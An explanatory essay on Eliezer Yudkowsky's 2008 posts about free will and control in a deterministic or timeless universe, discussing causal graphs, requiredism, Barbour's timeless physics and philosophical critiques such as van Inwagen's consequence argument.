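# Yudkowsky on control in a determined universe: "Thou Art Physics", "Timeless Control" and the posts around them

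## The problem of a fixed future, and the posts that address it

In May and June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published several posts about free will on the blog Overcoming Bias. They grew out of his long series on quantum mechanics on the same blog. That series had introduced readers to the ideas that physics may be deterministic and may not involve time at all, and some of them wondered what was left for a person to do. In *Timeless Control* Yudkowsky put their question this way: "If the future is determined by physics, how can anyone control it?" His answer is that people are part of the physics that fixes the future, so their choices help fix it.

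### Determinism and four views of it

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. The usual example is Newton's mechanics, in which the positions and velocities of all the particles at noon, together with the equations of motion, determine their positions at any earlier or later time. Quantum mechanics is deterministic only on some interpretations. Yudkowsky accepts the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe and a deterministic law governs all the branches together. Determinism is false on interpretations that leave outcomes to chance, though it is not obvious that a chance event in the brain would give a person any more control.

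Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky describes a compatibilist slightly differently, as someone who thinks one can define free will "intuitively and satisfyingly" in a way that fits deterministic physics. That makes the dispute sound like one over a definition, which few incompatibilists would accept.

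Libertarians, in the non-political sense, are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will. They hold that a choice is free only if the agent could have chosen otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature, so determinism must be false at least where people choose. They also require the choice to be the agent's own doing rather than luck.

Sceptics about free will hold that nobody has the control needed to truly deserve praise or blame. Some argue this from determinism. Others argue that chance would be no better, because in either case people do not make the selves their choices come from.

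An ordinary compatibilist replies that people act freely when their actions come from their own desires and reasoning, without force or compulsion. Such people would have acted differently if they had wanted or judged differently. All of this can be true in a determined universe.

Yudkowsky sides with the compatibilists, but he also holds that choice and control require determinism, at least in places, a view he named "requiredism". He seldom uses the phrase "free will" because people use it to mean too many different things. He defends control, by which he means that a person's deliberation brings about what happens next.

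A sceptic about free will can agree with Yudkowsky that people have this local sort of control. In a comment under *The Ultimate Source*, the last post in the series, a reader who leaned towards denying free will objected that nobody had ever doubted this. If that is right, the disagreement is about whether local control is enough for what people want from free will, such as real alternatives and deserved blame.

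### The assignment to readers

Yudkowsky began by giving his readers homework rather than arguing for any of these positions. About three months before *Thou Art Physics*, he asked them to do a "stack trace" of the mental algorithms that produce debates about free will, and *Thou Art Physics* repeats the assignment. Programmers consult a stack trace when a program fails, to see which procedure had called which at the moment of failure. Readers were likewise supposed to find the procedures in the human mind that make the question of free will come up and make it feel impossible to answer.

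This differs from arguing over whether free will exists. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky observed that a crushing proof against free will would feel like a win, and that people enjoying the win might not notice how much the proof left unexplained. They would still have the intuitions that started the debate. He considers an answer finished only when it leaves no sense of a remaining question and no suspicion of having been fast-talked.

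Yudkowsky (1997) had already taken this approach in *Free will*, a message he sent in January of that year. He traced everything people say about free will to the way they view causality, reasoning that they were talking about free will long before they knew any physics. He also thought the problem fairly easy, and in *Free Will (Solution)* he recommends it as practice for aspiring reductionists, people who want to explain complex things wholly through their parts and how the parts interact. According to *Free will*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the posts, he at first meant to leave the problem as practice but later found that he had to write out the solution.

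Explaining how the mind produces an intuition does not by itself discredit it, just as a full account of what happens in someone's head when they add two and two does not discredit arithmetic. To discredit the incompatibilist's intuition, Yudkowsky has to show that the mind would produce it whether or not it were true, and then that nothing in the incompatibilist's arguments holds up without it. The posts attempt the first at length, but spend much less time on the arguments that academic incompatibilists have published.

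### The posts in order

The first of these posts, *Timeless Physics* (27 May 2008), presents the physicist Julian Barbour's proposal to remove time from fundamental physics. Yudkowsky adds his own argument that things change from one moment to another, but a single moment does not change. A lamp can be off at 7:00 and on at 7:02, but nobody has ever found it off at exactly 7:02, then looked at that same 7:02 again and found it on. He says that, as far as he could recall, he worked this out before he read Barbour, while developing a theory of decision. He postpones the discussion of free will.

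People normally tell a cause from its effect by which came first, so a universe without time might seem to have no causes. In "Timeless Causality", of 29 May, Yudkowsky argues in reply that patterns of correlation can reveal which way causation runs, even to someone who does not know the order of events. Hans Reichenbach had earlier tried to define the direction of time through causation, and Glymour reconstructs his arguments in *As Time Goes By*. In the same post, Yudkowsky disagrees with Barbour, who ties each conscious moment to a single frozen arrangement of matter. Yudkowsky prefers to tie experience to the causal relations between arrangements.

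In *Thou Art Physics*, posted on 6 June, Yudkowsky addresses free will directly. He argues that a person and physics do not compete for control of the future, because the person is made of physics. *Timeless Control*, posted a day later, deals with the words "determined" and "control", and with the confusion that results when people describe a timeless structure in words such as "already" and "before".

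The remaining three posts address what determinism seems to take away. In *Causality and Moral Responsibility* (13 June) Yudkowsky compares a person to an adding machine. A machine built from Lego really adds, even though it is deterministic and somebody designed it to add. In the same way, he argues, a person whose decision has causes really decides, and is responsible for the decision. *Possibility and Could-ness* (14 June) concerns the word "could", as in "I could have left the child in the burning orphanage". He wrote it because he planned to discuss artificial intelligence later and expected someone to object that a machine cannot make choices, since it could not have done anything else. In *The Ultimate Source* (15 June) he rejects the demand that a free agent be the first and only origin of a decision, because every event has many causes and a long history.

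### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

Nearly all of these posts rely on causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. In the formal version, as LessWrong's *Causality* describes it, each variable also has a rule for working out its probable value from the values of its direct causes. Yudkowsky took the method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

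His own example in *Timeless Control* is a dropped glass of water. Add an earlier cause, a bumped elbow, and the graph has three variables, each with the value 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

B (someone bumps my elbow) → D (I drop the glass) → S (the water spills)

Suppose the rules are as simple as possible, with D = B and S = D. Somebody bumps the elbow, so B = 1, and therefore D = 1 and S = 1. This little world is deterministic because the value of B determines D and S.

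A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, for instance "If I hadn't dropped the glass, the water wouldn't have spilled." To evaluate it on the graph, we replace the rule for D with D = 0. B keeps its value because it is upstream of D. Since S = D, S is also 0, and the water stays in the glass. The counterfactual is true, even though B had already determined that the water would spill.

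Now suppose the arrows run from B to D and from B to S, but not from D to S. The actual history is the same, with all three variables at 1, but setting D to 0 no longer affects S, so the counterfactual is false. Whether a choice "makes a difference" in this sense therefore depends on where the arrows go, which we can't work out just from the fact that everything follows from an earlier state.

The calculation describes an altered diagram, not another way the same world could have run from the same start, because B = 1 and D = 0 never occur together under the original rules. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit, writing that counterfactuals are untestable and unobservable, and are facts only if one counts them as mathematical properties of certain causal diagrams. Libertarians about free will want "I could have done otherwise" to mean more than that.

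### The block universe

The block universe is all of space and time considered as one four-dimensional whole, with no moving present. Dinosaurs, this morning's breakfast and the year 2300 are all in it at different points along the time dimension, much as Lima and Oslo are at different places on the globe.

Special relativity gives this picture much of its support. Two observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening at the same time, and neither is more correct under the laws of physics. The disagreement is about vL/c² for relative speed v and distance L, where c is the speed of light, so at walking pace it is tiny for nearby events but grows with distance. If one person stands on a pavement and another walks past at one metre per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, their ideas of what is happening there "now" differ by about three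 days. If no single "now" runs through the whole universe, it is hard to say that only the present is real, or that the future does not exist yet, because there is no agreed line between present and future.

Yudkowsky writes that relativity "outlaws" any global present, and that this is widely believed to suggest the block universe. "Suggest" is more accurate than "outlaws" because, as one of his commenters pointed out, absolute time might exist undetected. Someone who believes in a real, moving present can take this position, but must then accept a fact that no experiment reveals.

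Time is one of the block's own dimensions, so duration exists only inside the block. Yudkowsky therefore insists that the block is neither instantaneous nor eternal, and that it does not last for fifteen seconds either. People easily misuse the picture by imagining the block as a solid object that lasts for a very long time, which makes the future seem to have been there before anyone chose it.

A block universe also doesn't have to be deterministic. It is deterministic only if one slice of the block, together with the laws of physics, fixes all the others. A block could contain a radioactive atom that decays on Tuesday even though Monday's slice and the laws don't determine that it will.

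### Barbour's timeless physics

In *The End of Time* (1999), the British physicist Barbour set out a more radical idea than the block universe, which still has a time dimension. In timeless physics, the fundamental description of the universe contains no time variable.

In *Timeless Physics* Yudkowsky approaches the idea by asking what time it is and how anyone knows. Changing the clock on a computer does not change the time, because the buildings outside and the stars overhead still show the old date. But if every atom in the universe, including those in every brain, jumped at once to a position suitable for the year 2108, no clock, star or memory would show that it was "really" still 2008. Similarly, if everything stopped for ten million years and then went on, nothing could register the pause. People who think they can picture such a pause are using their own continuing thoughts as an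 outside clock.

The physics takes a little setting up. A configuration, r, is a complete arrangement of all the particles. For three particles it amounts to a triangle, and the space of all configurations is then a space in which every point stands for one triangle. Quantum mechanics assigns to each configuration, at each time t, a complex number called an amplitude. The function that does so is the wavefunction, ψ(r, t), and in standard physics it changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which for particles of equal mass m reads:

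iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∇²ψ + Vψ

The left side gives the rate at which ψ changes with time. The right side has a term for how ψ curves across the space of configurations and a term for the potential energy V of each configuration; ħ is a constant of nature. For one hydrogen atom on its own, t is needed to tell different times apart, because the atom can return to an arrangement it has had before.

Now let r stand for the positions of all the particles in the universe. The universe is expanding, stars burn their fuel and people age, so the whole configuration never repeats. Each configuration includes the state of every clock. At two seconds after nine, for example, the particles of a wristwatch are in positions that show 9:00:02. Nobody has ever read t from anything except the positions of particles. Yudkowsky concludes that t is redundant and removes it using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring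 the simpler of two adequate theories. This leaves ψ(r), an unchanging distribution of amplitude over configurations. Time is then a pattern of relations among configurations, as when one contains what look like records of another.

This derivation is loose. At any one moment the wavefunction is spread over many configurations, and the spreads at different moments can overlap, so a configuration does not strictly determine one value of t. Yudkowsky himself says that ψ(r, t) is "pretty much" a unique function of r. Barbour has a stronger reason for taking the idea seriously. In the 1960s, physicists applied quantum mechanics to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and arrived at the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, usually written Ĥψ = 0, which contains no t. The problem of time is how to recover the time of ordinary experience from such an equation, and Barbour's answer is that there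 is no fundamental time to recover.

Yudkowsky opens his post by warning that serious physicists take the central idea seriously, but that it has no experimental proof and is not standard teaching. The warning still holds in 2026. Timeless physics is one of several proposals for an unsolved problem in quantum gravity, and quantum mechanics textbooks still use a time variable, t. Yudkowsky was much more confident in the idea than its status warrants. By the end of the post he writes that he can no longer imagine a universe with "real genuine time" in it, but this isn't evidence about physics.

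The question of control depends little on whether Barbour is right, because a universe can be deterministic without being timeless. Newton's universe has a single time shared by every place, and its inhabitants could still ask how anyone controls a future that the laws have fixed. Yudkowsky says in "Timeless Control" that people fall into the same confusion about choice without any notion of a block universe or timeless physics. The argument about the lamp at 7:02 also works with an ordinary time variable t. Barbour's proposal does add one difficulty, telling causes from effects without a time order, which "Timeless Causality" was meant to address. If Barbour is wrong, that difficulty disappears, and the case for control is, if anything, easier to make.

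## How a determined future can still be controlled

### A person inside physics

When people hear that physics fixes the future, Yudkowsky suggests in *Thou Art Physics*, they picture two causes competing for one effect:

Me → Future ← Physics

If Physics determines the Future completely, this graph leaves nothing for Me to determine. Yudkowsky thinks that the graph, as an unstated assumption, makes certain arguments sound reasonable, such as the claim in some neuroscience press releases that a brain scan has shown the brain, and not the person, making a choice. He doesn't claim that anyone believes in the graph explicitly.

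In Yudkowsky's corrected graph, only Physics has an arrow to the Future, and Me is a part of Physics. He compares a person to a hand. Nobody wonders whether the hand picked up a cup or only the fingers, thumb and palm did, because anyone can see that the hand consists of them. It is harder to recognise that a person consists of atoms, because we can't see this directly and there are many levels of organisation between the atoms and the person. As a result, "the atoms did it" sounds like an alternative to "I did it".

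A reader objected under *Timeless Control* that a superintelligence might one day explain everything people do in terms of atoms, and that the explanation would then have no need for "control". Yudkowsky replied that rainbows still exist even though optics explains them. Science did get rid of the gnomes in haunted mines, but that is because a full account of a mine contains nothing that fits the description of a gnome. A full account of a deliberating brain would contain processes that weigh and compare options, so deliberation, like the rainbow, would still exist after being explained.

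Drawing Me inside Physics refutes the idea that people and physics are rivals, but many incompatibilists never held that idea. They can agree that people are physical and still object that the process leading to a decision began long before the person was born. The drawing does not answer this objection, because Me is still a late stage of that process.

### Requiredism

Yudkowsky's requiredism holds that choice, control, agency and moral responsibility require determinism, but only in the parts of the world that a person controls. Someone who decides to make tea relies on that decision to move their arm and on the kettle to heat the water. Making the decision also requires order among their thoughts, because a later thought can correct an earlier one only if it depends on it.

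Yudkowsky argues that moving the mind outside physics would not help, because the mind and physics would then form a "Grand System" that determined the future. This shows that the question of control also arises for a soul, but not that the larger system would be deterministic. If nothing settled the soul's choices in advance, the Grand System would be indeterministic. Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think that no one would control such choices.

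The American philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, argued in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934) that free will requires determination. He claims that determinism is true in so far as people have free will, not that it is true without exception. He allows that there may be slight undetermined swervings, but calls them "no gain to freedom, but sheer loss of it". A decision with no cause does not come from what the person wants or cares about. Hobart compares it to having your legs suddenly spring up and carry you off somewhere you did not prefer to go.

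A commenter under *Thou Art Physics* saw no need for the new word "requiredism", and traced the idea to Hume. Versions of the argument, including Hobart's, appeared so often in the journal *Mind* that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen named it the *Mind* argument. Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, describes it as a family of arguments that indeterminism at key points leading to an action makes the action seem random, and hence unfree.

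Libertarians reply that "determined" and "random" are not the only possibilities, as another of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed out. A cause may raise the probability of its effect without guaranteeing it. This idea became popular only in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, and some libertarians build their theories on it. Suppose a witness has reasons to tell the truth and reasons to lie, and these give a 70% chance of truth and a 30% chance of a lie. Either way, she acts for reasons she really has. Yudkowsky's own causal graphs allow for this, since their arrows can carry probabilities. A light switch that works 99% of the time still gives its owner a good deal of control over the light.

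He could answer that the remaining chance is mere luck. Van Inwagen imagines God repeatedly returning the world to its state one minute before a witness makes an undetermined choice between lying and telling the truth. If she tells the truth in about 70% of the replays and lies in the rest, nothing about her explains why a given replay went the way it did, because she was exactly the same before the choice in all of them. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo similarly argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as free.

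The luck argument gives good reason to think that indeterminism adds nothing to control. It does not show that a little indeterminism destroys control, since the witness's choice would still depend mostly on their reasons. Saying that control "requires determinism" is therefore too strong, and "requires reliable causes" would be enough for Yudkowsky's purposes. Requiredism also does not establish compatibilism by itself, because if control needed determinism and determinism also ruled it out, control would be impossible in any universe. Van Inwagen finds arguments on both sides persuasive, which is why he calls free will a mystery.

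### The Determinator

In *Timeless Control*, Yudkowsky suggests that people imagine determinism as something that acts at a particular time. He calls this imaginary thing the Determinator. At 6:00 it writes down that someone will choose at 7:00 to turn on a lamp, and it separately writes down that the lamp will be on at 7:02. Deliberating at 7:00 would then be a waste of time, because the choice would not cause the outcome.

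The phrase "already determined" encourages this picture because "already" places something at a time before the choice. But the laws fix a whole history, which includes 6:30, 7:00 and 7:30 and is not itself located at 6:30. Within that history, the lamp is lit after the choice and because of it. Yudkowsky can therefore accept both that the state of the world at 6:30 determined everything later and that the water would have stayed in the glass if he had not dropped it. The first statement describes the whole history from outside time, and the second describes a cause and its effect within it.

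Incompatibilists can drop "already" without weakening their argument. They can say that the state of the world at 6:30, together with the laws, entails the choice at 7:00, and this claim doesn't mix perspectives. Yudkowsky's point does work against fatalism, the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Hobart had made the same distinction in reply to the physicist Arthur Eddington, who asked what significance his struggle to give up smoking tonight could have if physical laws had preordained a lit pipe between his lips tomorrow. Hobart answered that the laws preordain this only if he gives up the struggle: "The past cannot determine the event except through the present."

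### Changing a moment and determining it

A single moment does not change, although people also tend to assume that controlling something means changing it. For the lamp to be off at 7:02 and then, later, on at 7:02, "later" would have to refer to a second time dimension, which Yudkowsky calls meta-time. Suppose the lamp at 7:02 is off at 3:00 meta-time and on at 3:01 meta-time. Its state at 7:02 and 3:00 meta-time still never changes, so changing that would require a meta-meta-time, and so on without end. This regress does not depend on determinism, so nobody could change a moment in a universe full of chance either.

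Yudkowsky concludes that controlling a moment must mean determining it by causing what happens then, which he calls "timeless control". Flipping a light switch causes the room to be bright at 7:02, but it does not change 7:02 from dark to bright.

He also describes a sense in which people do change the future. A thing's "future-in-isolation" is what would happen to it if nothing outside acted on it. A rock rolling down a hill would, in isolation, reach the bottom. If someone stops it halfway and walks away, its future-in-isolation is now to stay where it is. This is close to what people ordinarily mean when they say that a warning or an operation changed someone's future. Nothing exists outside the universe as a whole, so nothing can change its future in this way.

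Yudkowsky uses the past to argue that a fixed outcome need not take away control. He supposes for the sake of argument that the future is open, and that at 6:30 someone freely rescues three toddlers from a burning orphanage. At 7:30 a critic says the rescuer deserves no credit, because the past is now fixed and the rescuer can no longer have chosen differently. Nobody would accept this. Yudkowsky asks why a fixed future should be any worse for freedom than a fixed past.

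The comparison works against anyone who thinks that being fixed is enough to make a choice unfree. A libertarian will answer that the rescue is fixed at 7:30 partly because of what the rescuer did at 6:30, and that nothing had settled it before then. Under determinism, the state of the world a century earlier had settled it. The fixed past gives no example of a free choice that earlier events settled, unless one already assumes compatibilism.

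### Two graphs for the dropped glass

The result depends on the direction of the arrows. Let P = 1 stand for the state of the world at 6:30 that leads to the accident, D = 1 for dropping the glass at 7:00:00, and S = 1 for the water spilling a second later. We test each graph as we did with the bumped elbow, by setting D to 0 and leaving P unchanged.

| Graph | Rules | Actual history | "Not dropped" set by hand |
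|---|---|---|---|
| past → present → future | D = P, S = D | P = 1, D = 1, S = 1 | P = 1, D = 0, S = 0 |
| past → present and past → future | D = P, S = P | P = 1, D = 1, S = 1 | P = 1, D = 0, S = 1 |

The water stays in the glass only under the first graph. The second graph, the Determinator's, fits the actual history equally well, so we can't use that history to choose between them. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for choosing the first.

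One reason is locality. In physics, influences pass through neighbouring places and moments, but an arrow straight from 6:30 to 7:00:01 would jump over everything in between. Anything the earlier state contributes to the spill must be carried by something physical at 7:00:00, such as the falling glass. This reason is strong because the known laws do work step by step. It rules out the jump but doesn't settle which way the steps run, since a chain from future to present to past would be just as local.

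His other reason is that nobody can compute the future from the past without also computing something exactly like the present on the way. This is false in general. For a planet orbiting a star, with nothing else nearby, a formula gives the position a century from now without any of the positions in between. The claim is much more plausible for a person making a decision, since no comparable shortcut is known for a brain. Even so, how we calculate an event does not establish what causes it. With reversible laws, one could also calculate backwards from the spill and pass through the drop on the way to 6:30, even though the spill didn't cause the drop. His argument therefore depends mainly on locality.

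If the first graph is right, a familiar argument has a gap. Ismael's *Physics and Free Will* sets out the argument in four steps. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe entail all our actions. We have no control over the initial conditions. We have no control over the laws. Therefore we have no control over our actions. By the same reasoning, the person holding the glass at 7:00 has no control over the spill, because the laws and the state of the world at 6:30 together entail it and the person controls neither. But on the first graph, the spill depends on whether that person drops the glass. If control is this kind of dependence, lacking control over the laws and the initial conditions does not imply lacking control over our actions. Incompatibilists will reply that control should mean more than this.

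### Which way the arrows point

The first graph must have an arrow from the drop to the spill, and it is not obvious that a deterministic universe contains such arrows. In "Timeless Causality", Yudkowsky gives the example of two sisters, Alpha and Betty, who throw rocks at his window when their parents are out of town.

Suppose the parents are away half the time. When they are away, each girl independently throws a rock with probability 1/2. Neither throws when the parents are home. Any rock breaks the window. Out of eight typical days, the parents are home on four. On the other four, neither girl throws on one day, only Alpha throws on another, only Betty on a third, and both on the fourth.

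If we know that the parents are away, the probability that Betty threw is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 when we learn that Alpha did not throw, because the girls decide separately. If we know only that the window is broken, three of the eight days remain, and Betty threw on two of them, so the probability is 2/3. Learning that Alpha did not throw then raises it to 1, since one of the girls must have broken the window.

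This difference shows which way causation runs. If it ran the other way, the state of the window would separately produce each girl's behaviour, and their behaviour would produce the parents' absence. Once we knew the state of the window, learning Alpha's behaviour would then give us no further information about Betty's. In fact, it raises the probability we assign to Betty's behaviour from 2/3 to 1. The parents' absence screens off the girls' actions from each other and the broken window does not, so the arrows run from the parents to the girls to the window.

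This depends on the earlier state producing each later value separately. In a counterexample from the commenter Dynamically Linked, someone uses the money in two bank accounts to buy the two biggest windows of equal mass that he can afford. Vandals break both, and some of the glass falls inside the house and the rest outside. The bank balances don't determine the second window's mass, because it also depends on the price of glass, so learning the first window's mass tells us more about the second. But the second window's mass is half the total mass of the fragments, so once we know that total, learning the first window's mass adds nothing, and Yudkowsky's test wrongly implies that the fragments caused the windows.

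The trouble with this example is that the bank balances omit the price of glass, which affects both windows. If we include the price, we can work out the second mass from either end, and the test gives no direction. Another reader objected instead that the example was cheating because the two masses always match. A different comment in the thread quoted Pearl's suggestion that the agreement between the direction of time and the direction found by statistics may be "a byproduct of the human choice of linguistic primitives". Yudkowsky had cited Pearl in support of the opposite view, that causal arrows are more fundamental than correlations.

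Yudkowsky admits that the test has a more serious limitation. It fails when the laws are one-to-one, meaning that each complete state has exactly one possible successor and one possible predecessor. The complete state at either end then determines everything in between, so the probability that Betty threw, given that state, is already 0 or 1, and learning about Alpha cannot change it. The Schrödinger equation is one-to-one, so on the many-worlds view that Yudkowsky accepts, the test does not work for the universe as a whole.

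He turns instead to a different pattern. If humanity sent colonists to distant clusters of galaxies and the expansion of the universe then carried the colonies out of reach of one another, we would expect them to have a lot in common, because they share a past. But we would be astonished to meet a spaceship full of English-speaking humans from an independently evolved Earth on the other side of the universe. Regions resemble each other in detail when they share a past, but not when they share only a future. This asymmetry is observable, though Yudkowsky concedes that calling the meeting surprising brings probabilities back in.

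The usual explanation for such asymmetries is that the early universe had very low entropy, meaning roughly that it was highly ordered, and that entropy has increased since. Yudkowsky doubted that this could replace causal arrows. He argued that one can compute a universe step by step from an ordered beginning, but that to get one that starts disordered and ends ordered, one would have to simulate a great many and discard nearly all of them. If the laws are reversible, however, one could start at the ordered end and compute backward in time. His argument therefore distinguishes the ordered end only by its low entropy.

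Entropy may still be enough for Yudkowsky, because control over ordinary events only requires causation to have a real direction at the scale of glasses and people. Heitmann's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation* (2024) examines the philosopher Barry Loewer's analysis of counterfactuals, which builds on David Albert's work on statistical mechanics. If an analysis of this kind succeeds, causation at that scale runs from dropping a glass to spilling the water, even though the microscopic laws run both ways in time.

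### Causation without time

Barbour's universe has no time order for the arrows to follow. The philosophers Sam Baron and Kristie Miller argued in 2015 that a timeless world could still contain causes. They assumed that one event causes another if the two are suitably distinct and the second would not have happened without the first. They described a timeless world with two entangled particles, whose spins must be opposite. If the first had not been spin-up, the second would not have been spin-down, so by their assumption the first spin causes the second.

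In *Causation in a Timeless world?*, Tallant answers with a metal rod, half red and half blue, spinning about its length. If the red half were turning at a different speed, so would the blue half, but nobody thinks that one half's rotation causes the other's. Tallant reaches the same verdict about a world that consists of a single instant of the spinning rod. That world has no history, so the dependence can't reflect an earlier event, such as someone soldering the halves together. He concludes that when a feature of a whole system and the state of one part together necessitate the state of another part, the dependence is not causal. For example, a coin that lands heads up must be tails down, but neither fact causes the other.

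Tallant still thinks that causation without time is possible. In an earlier paper, he imagined removing the relations "earlier than", "later than" and "simultaneous with" from an ordinary world, and claimed that every counterfactual would stay the same. Baron and Miller replied that if the laws also stay the same, time makes no physical difference, and if the laws change, the counterfactuals may change too. Tallant now concedes the point but says that he needs only some counterfactuals to survive. He orders a series of instants by their entropy and supposes that an event in one would not occur without a different event in another, which is enough for causation on a counterfactual theory.

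Yudkowsky is right to answer "yes" only tentatively. He assumes that the dependence holds across instants, which is much of what a sceptic would deny, and someone might object that ordering instants by entropy reintroduces time under another name. For him, the result is useful mainly because it shows that removing time does not obviously remove causes.

### Causes from a participant's point of view

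*Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* (Ismael 2007) helps Yudkowsky's position in one way and weakens it in another. The basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, and they contain nothing like a push. Ismael thinks people get the idea of a push from acting on things and watching the results, and then wrongly project it onto the laws. If so, the first moment of the universe does not force anyone to do anything.

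The causal arrows that Yudkowsky needs are also missing from the laws. Following Pearl, Ismael treats causal information as information about what would happen if an intervention from outside changed one variable. Bad breath goes with cancer because smoking causes both, but curing bad breath would not prevent cancer. But nothing outside the universe can intervene in it, and Pearl writes that in a model of the whole universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

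For Ismael, interventions belong to the point of view of someone making a decision. Someone sketching a building can check the sketch against the building, but someone deciding whether to raise her arm has no such fact to check, because whichever decision she makes will make "I hereby decide to do this" true. From her point of view, the decision is a free variable, and she needs to know what would follow from each option. On this account, anyone who acts needs causal thinking, but an observer outside the universe would see only correlations.

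Yudkowsky could accept Ismael's account and keep his answer to the fatalist. The Determinator's causal arrows are no more part of the laws of physics than Yudkowsky's are, and a person who is deciding has good reason to use the graph in which the decision affects the future. But Yudkowsky would have to give up his claim that people's choices control the future as part of the causal structure of the universe, because on Ismael's account that structure appears only from the position of someone inside the universe who has to act.

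## Whether one could have done otherwise, and who is responsible

An incompatibilist can accept that people's choices cause later events and still think free will requires more. On this view, the person must also have been able to choose differently, or must be the ultimate source of the choice. Without one of these, nobody really deserves praise or blame.

### The consequence argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, van Inwagen (1975) imagines a judge who can spare a criminal from execution by raising his right hand at time T. Nobody is pressuring the judge, he is not drugged or paralysed, and he deliberates calmly. He leaves his hand down and the criminal dies.

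Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, P a complete description of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics taken together. What philosophers now call the consequence argument then runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. P would have been false if the judge had raised his hand at T.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
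4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ and L entail P, then he could have made "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have made "P₀ and L" false, he could have made L false.
6. He could not have made L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Van Inwagen supports line 5 with the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can make this statement false only if he can visit Alaska, because he can do nothing about the Armada. For line 6, he supposes that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist could build an accelerator that would make protons do so. Then "nothing travels faster than light" would be true but not a law, even if the physicist never builds the accelerator, because nobody can perform an experiment that would show a law to be false.

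In this argument, van Inwagen denies that, if determinism is true, the judge was able to raise his hand. He can still agree that the criminal would have lived if the judge had raised it, just as the water would have stayed in the glass if nobody had dropped the glass.

### How a planner uses "could"

Yudkowsky begins *Possibility and Could-ness* with simple planners, which were among the earliest AI programs. A planner receives a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions that turn one state into another. It can work forward from the start, labelling each state that some action would lead to as "reachable", and then continue from those states until it has labelled the goal. Someone in San Jose who knows how to drive to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can label Berkeley as reachable before setting out. The actions themselves must be labelled reachable before the search begins,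 or the program would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky calls them "primitively reachable".

To choose between two actions, the program reasons roughly like this: if the output were A, state X would follow; if it were B, state Y would follow; Y is better than X; so the output is B. It has to work out the consequences of A even though it was never going to choose A. (Explaining what it means to suppose that a fixed program returns a different output is a separate problem in logic.) Yudkowsky claims that nobody can write a decision algorithm that skips this step and directly returns the only output it can. The claim holds for anything that chooses by comparing consequences, though not for a reflex, which produces a response without considering others.

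Yudkowsky thinks human brains plan in a similar way, and that the label "reachable" feels from the inside like being able to do something. A planner also has a label for options it has ruled out, such as building a perpetual motion machine. When people hear that only one future is physically possible, they attach this second label to every action but one, so determinism seems to contradict their experience of choosing. Yudkowsky sees no contradiction, because "I could do it" means "I would do it if I chose to". In this sense, someone at the top of a cliff could step off it even if their brain will never choose to, which makes it physically impossible that they will. He wrote in a comment, "Choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently."

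Philosophers call this a conditional analysis of "could". Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace it from David Hume in 1748 through G. E. Moore and Dickinson Miller (Hobart) to A. J. Ayer in 1954. They say it was popular until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it in the 1960s. Yudkowsky also explains why a deterministic chooser would need to consider alternatives.

That explanation helps answer an objection from poke, a commenter on *Possibility and Could-ness*, who said one could equally claim that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to". Nothing in Mars compares positions and moves it to the best one, whereas a person's brain compares options, and the comparison affects what the person does.

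The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a harder problem. An efficient planner never considers most of its options, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit, but we still think of them as possible. Aaronson asked whether a slower algorithm that examined more options would therefore have more choices. Yudkowsky could reply that an option counts if the planner would label it reachable if it considered it. But then what people can do depends on how they are built as well as on the labels currently in their heads.

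Another commenter, Tom McCabe, made a similar point. Yudkowsky had challenged readers to say what arrangement of matter makes it true that there could be four apples on a table when there are three. McCabe contrasted an ordinary kitchen table with one wired to explosives that go off if anyone adds more weight. He argued that possibility is not purely in the mind, because the difference between these tables is physical.

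### Someone who cannot want the alternative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the kind of example that led most philosophers to abandon the simple conditional analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. On her sixteenth birthday her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond Labrador puppy or a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she was not able to pick it up.

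By Yudkowsky's definition, Danielle could have picked up the blond puppy, because lifting a puppy is one of her basic actions. His cliff example has the same structure. He might accept this result and say that nothing was wrong with her arms, but then his "could" would not distinguish her from someone who merely prefers black dogs. That difference matters when we are deciding whether to blame someone for leaving a blond puppy in danger.

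The two people differ in how they respond to reasons. Someone who just prefers black dogs would pick up the blond puppy to save it from a passing car, but Danielle would not. A person who would never step off a cliff for fun might do it to escape a fire. A deterministic planner can have this flexibility, so a compatibilist can add it to the definition, but Yudkowsky's post does not. He does say in *The Ultimate Source* that the feeling of freedom can be absent when a decision is so overwhelmingly forced that he never perceived any uncertainty. That might exclude Danielle, but it would also exclude an ordinary walker who never thinks of stepping off the cliff.

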